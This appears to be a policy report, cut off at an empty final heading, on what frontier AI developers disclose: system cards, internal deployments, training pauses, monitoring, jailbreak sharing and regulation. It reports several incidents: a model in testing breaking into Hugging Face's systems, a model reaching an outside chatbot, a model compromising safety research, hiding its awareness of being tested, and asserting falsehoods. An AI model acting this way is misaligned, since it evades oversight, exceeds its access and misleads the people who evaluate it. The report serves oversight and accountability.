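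Thirteen of the 16 participants (81%) said they needed the model, but the sample is small. Even if everyone had answered independently, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 57% to 93%. The participants worked in teams, so their answers were probably not independent, which would make the true uncertainty larger. In a second scenario, on rare earths, 14 of 16 participants said they needed the model, which makes it less likely that the first result was a fluke.

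Anthropic's written observations may be more informative than any of these figures. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 was highly capable at reviewing literature and analysing data, but cited papers that were only superficially relevant and overestimated the novelty of its minor variations on existing work. These weaknesses would help explain how a model could save people weeks of effort and still produce plans that the graders thought unworkable. Later testers can also check for these specific weaknesses.

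New tests would help too. In its review of the previous model, Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR said the newest automated CB-2 test it knew of was an RNA sequence design task from a card dated 28 May 2026.

Answering every question in full could be dangerous if the answers taught readers how to get forbidden help from the model. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that a developer leave such details out of the public report and give them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute. That body would then provide a statement for the report. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three frontier model reports from spring 2025 with the checklist and argues for publishing as much as possible. Several developers already share many details privately with such institutes, but publication lets a wider range of experts suggest improvements to the tests.

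The checklist measures only how well a company describes a test, an important limit that the paper acknowledges. A developer could answer all the questions about a poor test and get full marks.

### The model and the product around it

People usually use a model through a product that adds standing instructions (the "system prompt"), filters, tools and monitoring. These additions can change a result as much as a new model does.

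For example, Anthropic tested Sonnet 5.5 for political even-handedness with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. The requests in each pair asked for the same thing from opposite sides. Anthropic first ran the test through the API, which developers use to build their own products, with no added instructions. It then repeated the test on claude.ai, its consumer product, where the system prompt tells the model to engage fairly with different views. One measure was how often the model acknowledged other points of view.

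| | Sonnet 5 | Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| API, no added instructions | 45.7% | 41.4% |
| claude.ai | 52.9% | 60.2% |

On this measure, the new model was slightly worse than the old one through the API and clearly better on claude.ai. A business that builds on the API starts with the result in the first row and has to write its own instructions to improve on it. If Anthropic had published only the second row, that business would have had the wrong information.

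A card can also become out of date while the model stays the same, because products and tests change after release. On 29 September 2026 OpenAI added an appendix to its card for GPT-6 Astra about dots, its new always-on agents, which run on that model. An always-on agent can do damage in ways that a chatbot cannot, and the original card did not cover these agents. A week earlier OpenAI had added a note that it had updated some of its alignment tests, with Astra's results on the new versions in the appendix.

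Anthropic revised its June card within two days of releasing it. The original text described new measures that limited the model's effectiveness when users asked for help building advanced language models. Willison drew attention to the passage because users would not know when these limits applied. By 11 June, Anthropic had added a note that the earlier text described the "initial version" of these safeguards. It also corrected several charts labelled "Mythos" instead of "Fable", so copies saved on release day have the wrong version of the model on some results.

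### What a hundred model cards contain

Mamirov and colleagues also studied 100 model cards from Hugging Face. For each card, they marked 11 subjects as detailed, mentioned only, or absent. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, its evaluation metrics and the computing power it requires.

The paper found that cards often mentioned safety tests, bias and limitations but rarely described them in detail. This finding is stronger than its best-known claim, that safety-critical subjects often appeared in fewer than 50% of cards. The paper's figures clearly support that claim only for interpretability (how a model arrives at its output), which about 20% of cards covered. About 65% covered safety evaluation, and roughly 60% covered bias and fairness or the uses for which the model is unsuitable.

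Even that finding applies only loosely to frontier developers. The sample included models of many types and sizes, and the maker of a small image classifier has little reason to test whether it helps people make biological weapons. The few companies that publish cards of 200 pages or more are also not typical of the field, even if Hugging Face is representative of AI documentation in general, as Mamirov and colleagues argue, citing an earlier study of 32,000 cards.

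In a second exercise, the researchers scored 50 models, including some from frontier developers. Software searched the web for each item on a list, and three language models classified the information as detailed, superficial or absent by majority vote. The whole exercise cost less than $3. Safety evaluation counted for 25 of the 100 points, and critical risks such as cyberattacks for another 20.

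xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80%, while most providers scored below 60%. Tests for deceptive behaviour accounted for the largest loss, 148 points in all. Since that item was worth four points per model, 50 models could lose at most 200, so the group missed about three-quarters of the available credit.

These scores measure how much a developer has written on each subject, not whether it is true or whether the tests were good. A search can also miss a passage deep in a long document, which is then counted as absent. Mamirov and colleagues do not report comparing the language models' marks with those of human readers. They also say their scheme has 23 subsections, although their table lists 36. The scores are an easy way to find gaps that deserve a closer look, but a difference of a few points between two companies means little.

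### Cards that software could read

The 100 cards had 947 different section titles. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 of them, and even licence information appeared under eight. This variety makes automatic comparison difficult, though a person can usually guess that "How to use" and "Usage" mean the same thing.

Mamirov and colleagues propose a core set of 20 to 30 fields that every developer of a high-impact model would fill in to supplement existing cards. The fields would include the model's name and version, a summary of its training data, the exact names of the benchmarks, known limitations and safeguards. Developers would publish the information both as a document for people and in JSON, a text format that programs can read. The researchers also plan to use their scoring system to track each model across versions, so readers could see when a developer added a test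 or dropped one without saying so.

A file like this would solve some of the problems above. If OpenAI changed a field when it launched dots, every business that depended on Astra could get an automatic alert. Fields for the exact version and the safeguards in force would make it harder to confuse Fable's results with Mythos's. But like a card in any other format, the file would go out of date if OpenAI didn't treat a new product as a reason to update it.

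Standard fields can also make results look more comparable than they are. In a file, the two CyScenarioBench scores would appear under the same name, and the note about different tasks would be easy to lose. The phage exercise would be even harder to fit in, because its most useful part was a description of how the model failed. Mamirov and colleagues also recognise that developers may write to raise their scores, but they expect comparisons across companies and over time to expose this.

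### Evidence that the seller selects

A system card holds more evidence about a model than any other public document, and the company that wrote it also sells the model. In *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, researchers at the Norwegian institute Simula describe how this affected the June card, which they compared with four earlier Anthropic cards and with others from OpenAI and Google. They concluded that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, because these depended on Anthropic's own testing methods, large computing budgets or settings that the public API does not offer. Similar practices were common across the industry. Anthropic disclosed more than OpenAI or Google about test material in its training data, although it had stopped giving some details.

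The sharpest criticism from Simula's researchers was that Anthropic's card for Mythos 5 reported worsening safety results quietly, beneath a reassuring headline. The card included the UK AI Security Institute's finding that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research, which means working against attempts to test and evaluate it. It also disclosed that the model and its safeguards had become worse at blocking prompt injection and at handling conversations about self-harm. The researchers found comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

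Emphasis matters more in a long document because people who cannot read 319 pages rely on the summary, which the developer also writes. In its short overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes the model as "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios" than GPT-5.6 Sol, but readers have to go to the full card to learn how often Astra still fails. Anthropic's summary for Sonnet 5.5 is more candid. It says that the model gave slightly more wrong answers to factual questions than Sonnet 5 did and was more willing, when pressured, to assert things it believed false.

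Comparing companies is harder still because each decides what to cover. Among the 2025 documents that Mamirov and colleagues reviewed, xAI's document for Grok 4.1 concentrated on refusals and resistance to attack, while Meta's for Llama 4 emphasised its environmental footprint. OpenAI's for GPT-5 had the most extensive safety tests, including work by several outside organisations. Anthropic's for Claude 4.5 had the most detail on the system as a whole, with sections on cheating during training and the model's own welfare. If one company's card omits a subject that another's covers, a reader cannot tell whether the company did not run the test or ran it and did not publish the result.

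## What is disclosed about models still in training or used only inside the company?

Developers normally publish a system card when they release a model, and by then the model may have been in use inside the company for weeks. Anthropic's staff began using Claude Mythos Preview, the first of the Mythos models, on 24 February 2026, and the company announced it publicly on 7 April.

Some dangers begin well before release. A thief can copy a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, as soon as they exist, and would get them without a finished product's filters. A model can also do damage during testing, as an unreleased OpenAI model did in July when it broke into Hugging Face's systems. Another danger arises when a model is used to speed up AI research. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's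 finding that Mythos Preview made the company's staff four times as productive on average. The paper warns that a misaligned or compromised model doing such work could manipulate safety research, plant weaknesses in code or poison the training data of its successors. A card published with the successor would come too late to prevent that.

### Before training starts

In the 2024 Seoul commitments, companies promised to assess risks "before and during training" where appropriate. In January 2025, Belfield listed eight kinds of information that companies could share before a large training run.

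| Information | Why it is useful | Why it is sensitive | Who should receive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start and end dates | Testers, security agencies, schools and job centres can prepare | Rivals could learn release plans and costs | The public or governments, after weighing costs and benefits |
| Computing power | Shows whether the run crosses a regulatory threshold; helps predict abilities | Rivals could estimate performance and costs | As above |
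| Training data | Shows, for example, whether the model will learn from biological sequences | Good data is a competitive advantage; copyright holders might find evidence for lawsuits | As above |
| Expected capability | Governments can prepare for a model near a risk threshold | Rivals could learn how good the model will be | As above |
| Monitoring during training | Shows that the company is looking for surprises | Details could reveal security weaknesses | The public, without the risky details |
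| Data centre's location, owner, energy source and size | Governments know who is training what, and where | Attackers could choose a target; rivals could estimate costs | The public where safe; otherwise governments |
| Security measures | Governments can see where a company needs help | Attackers could find weaknesses | The public learns whether security is adequate; governments get the details |
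| Planned testers, with their time and resources | Shows whether testing will be serious; testers can plan | Hardly sensitive, since companies name testers later anyway | The public |

A government can check the first four items against one another because researchers have found fairly regular relationships, called scaling laws, between a model's performance and the computing power and amount of data used to train it. If a company plans an enormous training run but predicts only modest abilities, a government can ask why. The check is imperfect because, as Charnock and colleagues point out, a model can become far more capable when it gets more computing power to work on each answer, and none of the four items covers that.

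These four items are also the ones companies most want to keep from rivals, and Belfield does not settle who should receive them. For each item, the paper says that companies must weigh the drawbacks of sharing it against the benefits, so a reluctant company can decide that the drawbacks are greater. The paper's advice on security is more definite. A company could say publicly that its protections meet its commitments, and tell its home government which level of RAND's five-level scale it has reached and what steps it has taken.

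Belfield expects sharing this information to take little extra work, since companies need all of it to plan a training run anyway. Competition law should not be an obstacle, as long as companies publish the information or give it to governments. A private exchange among a few competitors would be riskier.

The item on testers is the easiest to act on. If a company announces before training that an outside body will have eight weeks to test the model, and the system card later reports two, anyone could see the difference and the company would have to explain it. Belfield also hopes that if one company commits to trials with human participants, which cost more than automated tests but produce better evidence, others will try to match it.

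### While the model works inside the company

Charnock and colleagues, of MATS Research in Berkeley, define internal deployment by the work a model does. A model counts if it does AI research, writes training code, generates training data, tests other models or maintains the company's core systems. Earlier papers counted only models that nobody outside the company could use. Under the broader definition, a public coding model also counts if it helps to build its successor.

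The paper sorts the information into four categories.

| Category | Example questions | Why answers are sensitive | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Is the model a variant of a public one? How does it score on tests of AI research and software engineering? What share of internal computing goes to running it? | Rivals could learn research strategy, or hear of a new training run | Tell regulators first and the public after a short delay; publish only rough figures on computing |
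| Usage | Which tasks does it do? Does it work for seconds, hours or days without human direction? | Answers could reveal valuable methods, or embarrassingly little supervision | Publish a summary; give details to trusted third parties |
| Safety mitigations | What monitoring is in place? Has the company tested whether the model can fool it? | Attackers, or the model itself, could learn how to evade safeguards | Publish general accounts; send details through secure channels |
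| Governance | Which uses does the company forbid? Who has access? How often does it review its rules? | Answers could expose weak procedures | Publish a summary; let outsiders review the rest in confidence |

These remedies protect a company's secrets better than its reputation. A confidential report keeps a bad finding out of the newspapers, but a regulator who reads it may still conclude that the company is careless. Charnock and colleagues reply that developers benefit from finding problems early, which is true of a company that wants to know about them. They also acknowledge that pressure to publish could discourage a company from examining its practices closely, since it cannot be required to report a weakness it never found.

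For developers unwilling to answer everything, the paper gives priority to four questions:

- Which concerning behaviours does the company monitor, and how will it respond to them?
- How do its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models?
- What safeguards apply to the internal models?
- What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

The last figure would be especially informative, because a falling share would show that people are handing over the building of new models to AI. But Charnock and colleagues concede that it may belong in private summaries for regulators, so the public might never see it.

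They propose a report every 90 days, or sooner if the company's use of internal models changes significantly. For example, any change that invalidates the developer's last safety case could trigger an early report. They prefer a regular report to a section in the system card, because a card tied to one product can miss work that didn't contribute to a particular release. The schedule would also fit the quarterly summaries that SB 53 already requires.

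### Mythos Preview

Anthropic came close to this kind of reporting on 7 April, when it published a system card and a separate *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for a model it was not yet releasing generally. The card covered biological trials, tests of autonomy, a staff survey and examples of the model performing worse than Anthropic's researchers. It also explained how the model changed the analysis in the latest Risk Report. Anthropic judged the overall risk to be "very low, but higher than for previous models".

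The documents also revealed how Anthropic decides whether to let its own staff use a model. Before making Mythos Preview available in its agentic tools, the company set aside 24 hours for alignment tests. Staff from three teams ran about 12 sets of tests in parallel and found no coherent misaligned goals. But *Section 4a*, hugobowne's summary of part of the card, notes that these tests did not reveal the most concerning behaviours. Anthropic saw those only later, when it monitored how staff used the model.

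One reason may be that the model often recognised when it was being tested. According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, Anthropic's tools for examining the model's internal workings indicated that in about 29% of transcripts, the model suspected it was being tested but did not write this down.

IST's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions. Anthropic described the final model as "greatly improved". A card covering only the final version would therefore have left out most of the worst behaviour, even though the earlier versions were the ones Anthropic's staff had worked with.

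The disclosure may still have been late by Anthropic's own rules. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that the policy then in force called for a published discussion within 30 days of some internal deployments. Anthropic took 42 days. The post relies more on a second argument, that Anthropic had already given a small group of outside customers access to Mythos. If that counted as a public deployment, the discussion was due immediately. Both arguments depend on how one reads the policy.

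Anthropic continued the practice in its August Risk Report. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report: August 2026* notes that Anthropic's report described two internal models, one of them "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5". Anthropic also disclosed a case in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions, which would not have come to light through a product launch.

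OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is narrower. It covers internally used models only "in some cases", and only for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight. OpenAI has published some details of internal use. For example, its researchers used Codex, its coding agent, to monitor and debug the training of new Codex models. Charnock and colleagues would also want to know how long Codex worked without human direction and who checked the results.

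### Pauses as disclosures

News that a company has stopped or postponed training reveals something about a model that may not exist yet. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said by 30 July that the Hugging Face breach forced the company to pause training. OpenAI gave a fuller account on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had decided on 7 August that Astra might have Critical abilities in cybersecurity, and it told the public 11 days later, before it was sure and before it released the model. Belfield had asked companies to share such expectations before training, whereas OpenAI did so after much of the training, but still early enough for others to prepare.

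The August post also answered two of Charnock and colleagues' priority questions, on monitoring and safeguards. OpenAI admitted that its earlier monitoring had not covered every training run in which models used tools. The new system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. Staff are expected to pause the work if they cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. Other developers can use that figure to estimate what a similar system might cost them.

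The system examines a model's written reasoning as well as its actions. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that research by Anthropic and others has shown such reasoning does not always reflect a model's real motives. OpenAI said it had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions.

A second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, followed the incident in which a model in training reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI later disclosed that it can now halt a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. Halting output faster would have made little difference in September, because most of the delay came before the decision to stop. 日本時事新聞 also reports a more relevant change, that a job now stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet.

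On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from a vast body of text. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. He also disclosed that Anthropic had limited its staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring, and had paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

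Some press coverage treated these measures as one. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported the six weeks as a delay to the release of Anthropic's latest model. Readers would have thought that a finished model was waiting for safeguards, but Anthropic had not yet started training the model in question.

The importance of the delay is also disputed. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thought this estimate slightly too low. The two claims are compatible, because six weeks can be a large part of one company's lead and still make little difference to when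 dangerous models arrive if Anthropic's other research continues, as it does. Lifland expected a larger effect from another measure in Amodei's essay, a trial rule that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve its successors. He estimated that following this rule throughout the period of rapid progress would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

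Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the delay was a sacrifice. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) suggested that Anthropic might have finished one round of pretraining and moved its computers on to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would expose a fake pause. Belfield's first item would help. If Anthropic had published its planned start date in the summer, readers could have compared the delay with the plan, but they learned of the original date and its postponement at the same time. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news, so investors, at least, do not seem to have regarded the announcement as costly.

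### Could the news make rivals hurry?

A company that learns that a competitor has moved much of its computing power to automated research may feel forced to do the same. Formal models of technology races address this objection to disclosure, and Charnock and colleagues raise it themselves. Their main answer is that developers should give such figures only to regulators or to third parties bound to secrecy when publication might encourage a race. They consider the remaining risk minimal because regulators and other outsiders would be better able to oversee the companies. Better oversight is a good reason to accept some risk of racing, but it doesn't show that the risk is small.

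The answer also works better for some questions than for others. A list of forbidden uses gives a rival little reason to hurry. But disclosing how internal models differ from public ones, the second priority question, would tell competitors what they want to know. The Mythos Preview results that Anthropic published in April showed every other developer that a large jump in cyber abilities was possible.

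OpenAI has since argued that information about progress could help companies slow down together. ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that the company decided to publish how its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, has changed over time. OpenAI wants a common measure of progress so that all developers would have to show adequate safeguards at the same points. It says its own pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that a company that holds back alone can fall behind. Shared rules would let a developer see that its rivals faced the same limits, while without such rules the perplexity figures would mainly show each company how far behind it was.

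## Who receives which information?

Developers tend to respond to worries about theft, misuse and racing by giving the sensitive details to a few readers and a summary to everyone else. Whether a summary is enough depends on what the reader has to decide.

| Audience | Decisions | Information needed |
|---|---|---|
| Governments and their testing institutes | Whether to intervene before a release; what rules to write; which industries to warn | Full test results and methods, early enough to act on; security details |
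| Downstream providers | Which model to build on; which safeguards to add | Permitted uses; failure rates in their kind of product; notice of changes |
| Ordinary users | What to use a chatbot for; when to check its answers | Short, plain warnings |
| Third-party evaluators | Whether a developer's claims are right | Time, internal data and access to the model, including versions without safeguards |
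| Other developers | Whether their own models have the same flaw; how to fix it | Technical descriptions of attacks and dangerous abilities |
| The public | Which laws and politicians to support; whether to object to a company's conduct | The main findings about risk, with some reason to believe them |

### Governments and their testing institutes

Under the UK government's scheme, the central authorities that receive the full account can pass selected parts to other departments. A few details, such as the measures that protect a model from theft during development, may go straight to security agencies, which can look for weaknesses in those measures.

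Practice is more modest in the United States, where an executive order calls for a voluntary 30-day government review of new frontier models before release, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026). Earlier reports mentioned 90 days. A company that offered 90 days on its own would give its rivals a two-month head start. A review just before release would have come too late to prevent the July breach at Hugging Face, because OpenAI was still testing the model responsible.

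A testing institute has an advantage over a ministry because it can run the model as well as read about it. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5, and Anthropic published the institute's unflattering finding about the model's willingness to compromise safety research in its system card.

### The European Union's form

The EU has gone furthest in specifying who should receive which information. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) includes a Model Documentation Form with boxes showing which answers are for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, which are for national authorities in the member states, and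 which are for downstream providers.

Three items show how the columns work.

| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total model size | Number of parameters, to at least two significant figures | A range, such as 500 billion to 1 trillion | The same range |
| Computation used for training | Number of operations, to at least two significant figures | Order of magnitude only | Nothing |
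| Technical means of integrating the model | Nothing | Nothing | About 100 words on the instructions, tools and infrastructure required |

Suppose a developer trains a model with 2.4 trillion parameters, using 3.7 × 10²⁶ operations. The AI Office could see both numbers. A national authority would learn that the model has more than a trillion parameters and that training took on the order of 10²⁶ operations. A business that builds a product on the model would learn only that it has more than a trillion parameters. That is the top range on the form and has no upper limit, so the answer would be the same for a model ten times larger. This matters little to the business, since parameter count is a poor guide to whether a model suits its product. The third item goes only to downstream providers because they, unlike regulators, need to know how to connect the model to their own software.

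A cross in the first two columns means that an authority can receive the information, but developers send it only when the AI Office asks. Each request must give a legal basis and a purpose and cover only what is strictly necessary. National authorities have to go through the AI Office, for example when checking a high-risk system that a local company built on another developer's model. Downstream providers should get the information meant for them without asking. Developers also promise to keep the form up to date and to store old versions for ten years after a model goes on the market.

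The form is weakest on the subjects downstream providers most need to know about. It has no field for test results or known limitations. It requires developers to describe their checks for bias in the training data to the authorities, but not to downstream providers. A downstream provider can ask for any other information it needs to understand the model's capabilities and limitations, though a small company may not know what to ask. The developer should normally reply within 14 days, but it can protect its trade secrets. A separate chapter of the code covers further safety documentation for the most advanced models.

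The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among its signatories, but not Meta. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show in some other way that it meets the law's transparency requirements.

### What customers and users get in practice

Most businesses that build on a model work from its developer documentation, the technical pages that explain how to send it requests, connect it to tools and move to a newer version. Developers update these pages often because customers complain when they are wrong. The pages mainly cover how to make the model work, so a business that wants to know how it fails usually has to read the system card. For example, a company planning to let Claude Haiku 5.5 operate a computer would need to look in Anthropic's summary to find the 24.4% success rate for hidden instructions,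 and then decide whether to make its customers approve each purchase or email.

Usage policies set out what customers may not do with a model, such as develop weapons or run scams. They also protect the developer, which can close the account of anyone who breaks them. The UK government suggests using these policies to tell people which uses are forbidden, and the European form marks the policy as information for all three audiences.

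Ordinary users mostly see help pages and short notices inside the product. These explain how to change privacy settings or report a bad answer, and warn that the model makes mistakes. A general warning is easy to understand, but it does not help users judge whether an answer about a drug dose is more reliable than one about a recipe.

Some developers also publish descriptions of how they want their models to behave. OpenAI's is called the Model Spec, and Anthropic's is a constitution for Claude. The Model Spec explains whose instructions should take priority when OpenAI, a business using its model and that business's customer want different things. The business can use it to predict which of its instructions the model should refuse, and critics can use it to tell whether a model malfunctioned or did what its developer intended.

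A document that describes how a developer wants its model to behave doesn't tell readers how the model actually behaves. Anthropic's constitution sets a high standard of honesty for Claude, but the card for Mythos 5.1 reports that the model sometimes follows instructions to assert falsehoods. Someone who read only the constitution would expect the model to be more honest than it is.

Information can also get lost between the developer and the person using the product. The European form has a column for the company that builds a tutoring app but none for the students who use it. The students depend on that company to read the developer's warnings, work out which apply to its app and pass them on.

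### Third-party evaluators

An evaluator needs access to the model as well as documents about it. Besides versions without safeguards and enough time for testing, the UK government recommends giving outside evaluators:

- the ability to fine-tune the model, meaning to train it further, because anyone who obtained the weights could do the same;
- related models that differ in only one or two respects, such as size, so that evaluators can estimate what a larger one might do;
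- every component of the finished product, including its filters, because testers cannot find all the gaps in defences they cannot reach.

This access creates risks, because a model on an evaluator's computers is another copy that could be stolen. The UK government suggests that evaluators without good enough security use an interface that prevents copying. Developers could also check evaluators' identities or watermark the copies they provide. The guide says evaluators should be free to discuss their results, but it allows limits on information that is proprietary, dangerous or harmful to competition.

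Access varies widely. METR read Anthropic's private Risk Report and other unpublished data, whereas Simula's researchers, working from outside the company, could not reproduce several of the results in Anthropic's June card. The developer usually chooses who gets access, so an evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to be tactful.

### A private channel between developers

Suppose a company finds a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets around a model's safeguards, and suspects that it also works on its rivals' models. Publishing it would help attackers, and telling only the government would leave the rivals exposed until officials passed the warning on. The Frontier Model Forum set up a private channel for such cases in March 2025. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories of information that members may share:

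- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks or ways to corrupt training data;
- threats, such as the identity and methods of people trying to break into a model or manipulate it;
- capabilities of concern, such as an ability to help with weapons or cyberattacks, or to act autonomously.

The members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They may use what they learn only for listed purposes related to safety and security, such as improving their tests and safeguards. According to the Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026, members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks, and the Forum has used the agreement to develop guidance and test data on requests that could serve legitimate or harmful work in biology and cybersecurity. Some of these materials are too sensitive to publish. The Forum publishes other material on its website, as its executive director, Chris Meserole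 (2026), pointed out in testimony in June.

The Forum credits the channel with concrete improvements at member companies but does not describe any of them. The claim is plausible because a company that receives a working jailbreak can test its own model the same day. Nobody outside the Forum can tell how often the channel has led to improvements, or whether some members mainly receive warnings while others supply them.

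### Sharing, reporting and responding

In May 2026 the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguished three activities that people often confuse.

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | Continuously | After an incident, by a deadline | As soon as someone identifies an incident |
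| Who | Developers, researchers and governments, in all directions | Usually a developer, to an authority | The developer's own teams and those affected, with outside help if necessary |
| Why | To learn and prevent harm | To let authorities oversee the industry | To contain the damage and recover |

An incident like the July breach calls for all three. OpenAI's engineers and Hugging Face would have to stop the intrusion and repair the damage within hours. An authority would need a formal account, even an embarrassing one. Other developers would want to know how the model got past its controls so that they could check their own. They would not need a list of the stolen data or the name of the manager on duty.

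A single channel would do at least one of these jobs badly. Companies share freely only if they don't expect to be punished for it. If every jailbreak sent to the Forum might count as an incident the sender must legally report, lawyers would advise staff to send fewer. Reporting to an authority usually has to be compulsory, because the companies with the worst incidents have the strongest reason to keep quiet. The authority may also have nobody who can help contain the damage. The Forum also warns against deadlines so short that companies would have to explain the cause of an incident before they had found it.

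The Forum's advice on less serious events is more debatable. It argues that near misses and early warning signs generally belong in voluntary channels, since an authority that receives many minor reports could overlook the important ones. The UK government's guide asks companies to report near misses to the authorities as well. Under the Forum's approach, officials would learn of them only if companies chose to share them. The Forum's members would have to write the reports, so they benefit from a narrow definition of what must be reported. A short standard form for near misses, with no penalty attached, might address both concerns.

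### What competition law allows

US antitrust law treats some agreements between competitors, such as price fixing, as illegal whatever the motive. Courts judge most other cooperation by the "rule of reason", weighing how much it harms competition against how much it helps competition. Public safety is a different kind of benefit, and companies that use it to defend their cooperation tend to do badly in court.

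A company can probably warn a competitor about a jailbreak legally. But company lawyers have little official guidance on what the law allows, because the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in late 2024. The agencies were still working on a replacement in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). A company can ask either agency for an opinion on a specific plan, but the answer often takes months, and an attacker may find the same flaw in the meantime.

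Just Security's article describes how this caution has affected efforts to counter distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the outputs of another company's model. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have each disclosed evidence of Chinese companies doing this on a large scale. Each developer sees only the suspicious accounts on its own service, so developers could detect more distillation by comparing network addresses and patterns of use. But Meserole testified that the Forum's members "have not had a conversation about how to counter it" because of antitrust concerns. The article was written by people who advised the sponsors of a bill that would protect such cooperation, so they are not neutral on the remedy. They acknowledge that rivalry may also explain some of the silence.

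Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced that bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), in July. It would exempt companies that share information in good faith about certain risks, including weapons, theft by hostile states and loss of control over AI. A company relying on the exemption would have to prove that safety was essentially its only purpose, and recipients would need internal controls to limit other uses of the information. The exemption would not cover exchanges of price or cost information, so it might exclude a company's plans for computing power, which reveal much about its costs.

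The bill would also let companies agree to delay training or releasing a model if they first sent the Department of Justice a written notice explaining the risk and the planned restriction. The department would have to keep the notice from the public. Citizens could therefore learn that several companies had slowed down together over a serious danger without being able to read the notice the department received.

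Most of the criticism concerns possible agreements to slow down. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a panel of competition experts mostly rejected a special exemption for such agreements, though many wanted guidance from the agencies. One expert pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. The Trump administration also criticized the companies' request for an exemption, as reported in Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, and Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. A lawsuit described in Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) accuses the four companies of already coordinating a slowdown, possibly harming paying subscribers.

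These objections are much weaker against the exchange of jailbreaks. Agreements to delay releases make customers wait longer for models, but customers lose nothing when a rival's warning helps a company fix a flaw. Congress could protect such warnings without protecting agreements to delay. New guidance from the agencies would help in the meantime, though it would not stop private lawsuits.

### Does tailoring favour the largest companies?

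The UK government cautions that no company should get "privileged access" to information that gives it a competitive advantage. The Forum's channel partly fits that description. In August 2026, its six members included some of the richest companies in the world, but no startups and not Elon Musk's AI company, SpaceXAI. A member that is told about a jailbreak can fix its model before anyone uses the jailbreak, while a smaller developer may discover the same weakness when its customers are attacked.

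The category of dangerous capabilities is more sensitive. A report that a rival's model can now carry out a long cyberattack by itself is a safety warning, but it also reveals what the rival has achieved. The Forum's rules forbid a recipient from using the report commercially, but its staff will still know what the report said, and an outsider would struggle to prove that it had influenced a decision about research.

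The Forum plans to pilot sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers. This would reduce members' advantage, but each new participant could leak a jailbreak. A sensible compromise would be to warn any developer about flaws that affect its own models, but share details of dangerous capabilities only with developers that have strong security. The UK government has proposed that officials pass on sensitive material in anonymous form, which would also get information to companies that no industry group had invited.

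Membership could soon matter more. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that the three companies are modelling this frontier AI body on the organisation through which American brokers regulate themselves. If the founders based its standards on evidence that only they had seen, a newcomer would have to meet requirements it could not examine or dispute.

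### What is left for the public

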